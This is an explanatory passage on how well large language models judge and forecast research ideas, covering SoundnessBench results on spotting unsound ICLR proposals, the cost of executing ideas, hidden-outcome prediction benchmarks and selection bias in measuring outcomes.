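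Vague ideas can score too well when they are compared with later papers. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* Two Qwen2.5 models scored above GPT-4.1, but their forecasts were also broader, according to an assessment that ignored the outcomes. Li and colleagues could not determine how much of the advantage came from this breadth.

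### Unsound research plans

Some ideas will fail for reasons that a careful reader could see in advance, such as an experiment that cannot test the hypothesis. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs recognise such flaws in *SoundnessBench*. They extracted 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026 and removed the results. They labelled 641 proposals sound and 458 unsound based on the conference reviewers' soundness scores, and left out papers whose scores were middling or varied too much between reviewers.

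Twelve models judged the proposals one at a time, first with a standard prompt and then with a strict one that told them to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong. The table gives the average across all 12 models and the results for two of them.

| Judge and prompt | Unsound plans rejected | Sound plans approved | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, standard | 26.0% | 91.8% | 58.9% |
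| All models, strict | 80.1% | 36.2% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 64.6% | 74.6% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 28.2% | 97.2% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 72.2% | 66.4% | 69.3% |

With the standard prompt, the models approved 74.0% of the unsound plans. The strict prompt reduced this to 19.9%, but the models then rejected most of the sound plans too. On average, the strict prompt barely changed how well the models told the two kinds of plan apart (last column, where guessing would give 50%), although it did help Claude Opus 4.6.

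The conference reviewers had seen the results, so some of the flaws they penalised may not have been visible in the proposals. To check this, Ho and colleagues had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the same text the models saw. The models still approved 64.8% of the plans these experts called unsound. But when Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The models seem to notice obvious faults but often miss the subtler ones that real researchers leave in their plans.

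### Cost, delay and selection

Carrying out ideas is the most direct way to test them and the most expensive. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, the 43 projects and their reviews cost about $123,000, excluding computing. Automation can reduce this cost when the experiment is a computer program. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that runs hundreds of generated ideas in parallel. In one setting, it implemented more than 90% of the ideas from two Claude models.

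Laboratory work has no such shortcut, but the results of one experiment can be used to test several judges, which spreads the cost. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) is a growing collection of experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. The outcomes stay hidden from a model until the model has submitted its predictions.

Published comparisons are inexpensive to use and available immediately, but a new model may have been trained on them, so evaluators need to replace test sets regularly. Citations are also inexpensive to collect, but they take years to build up. Reviewers' soundness scores arrive within months, but they are opinions about a study and do not show whether its idea works.

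All these outcomes have a selection problem, because they exist only for ideas that somebody chose to pursue. Benchmarks and citation counts mostly leave out abandoned projects, and experimental papers tend to feature methods that worked. Even in the execution study, an LLM ranker or the first author chose the AI ideas from a much larger pool before random assignment, so the study can't show whether the rejected ideas would have done better.

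Suppose a judge picks 50 of 1,000 ideas and 20 of them work. To tell whether the judge helped, we need to compare this 40% success rate with the rate among the other 950 ideas. If a laboratory tries 50 of those at random and five work, the judge has helped, since its picks succeeded four times as often. But it has also rejected about 95 ideas that would have worked, nearly five times as many as it found.
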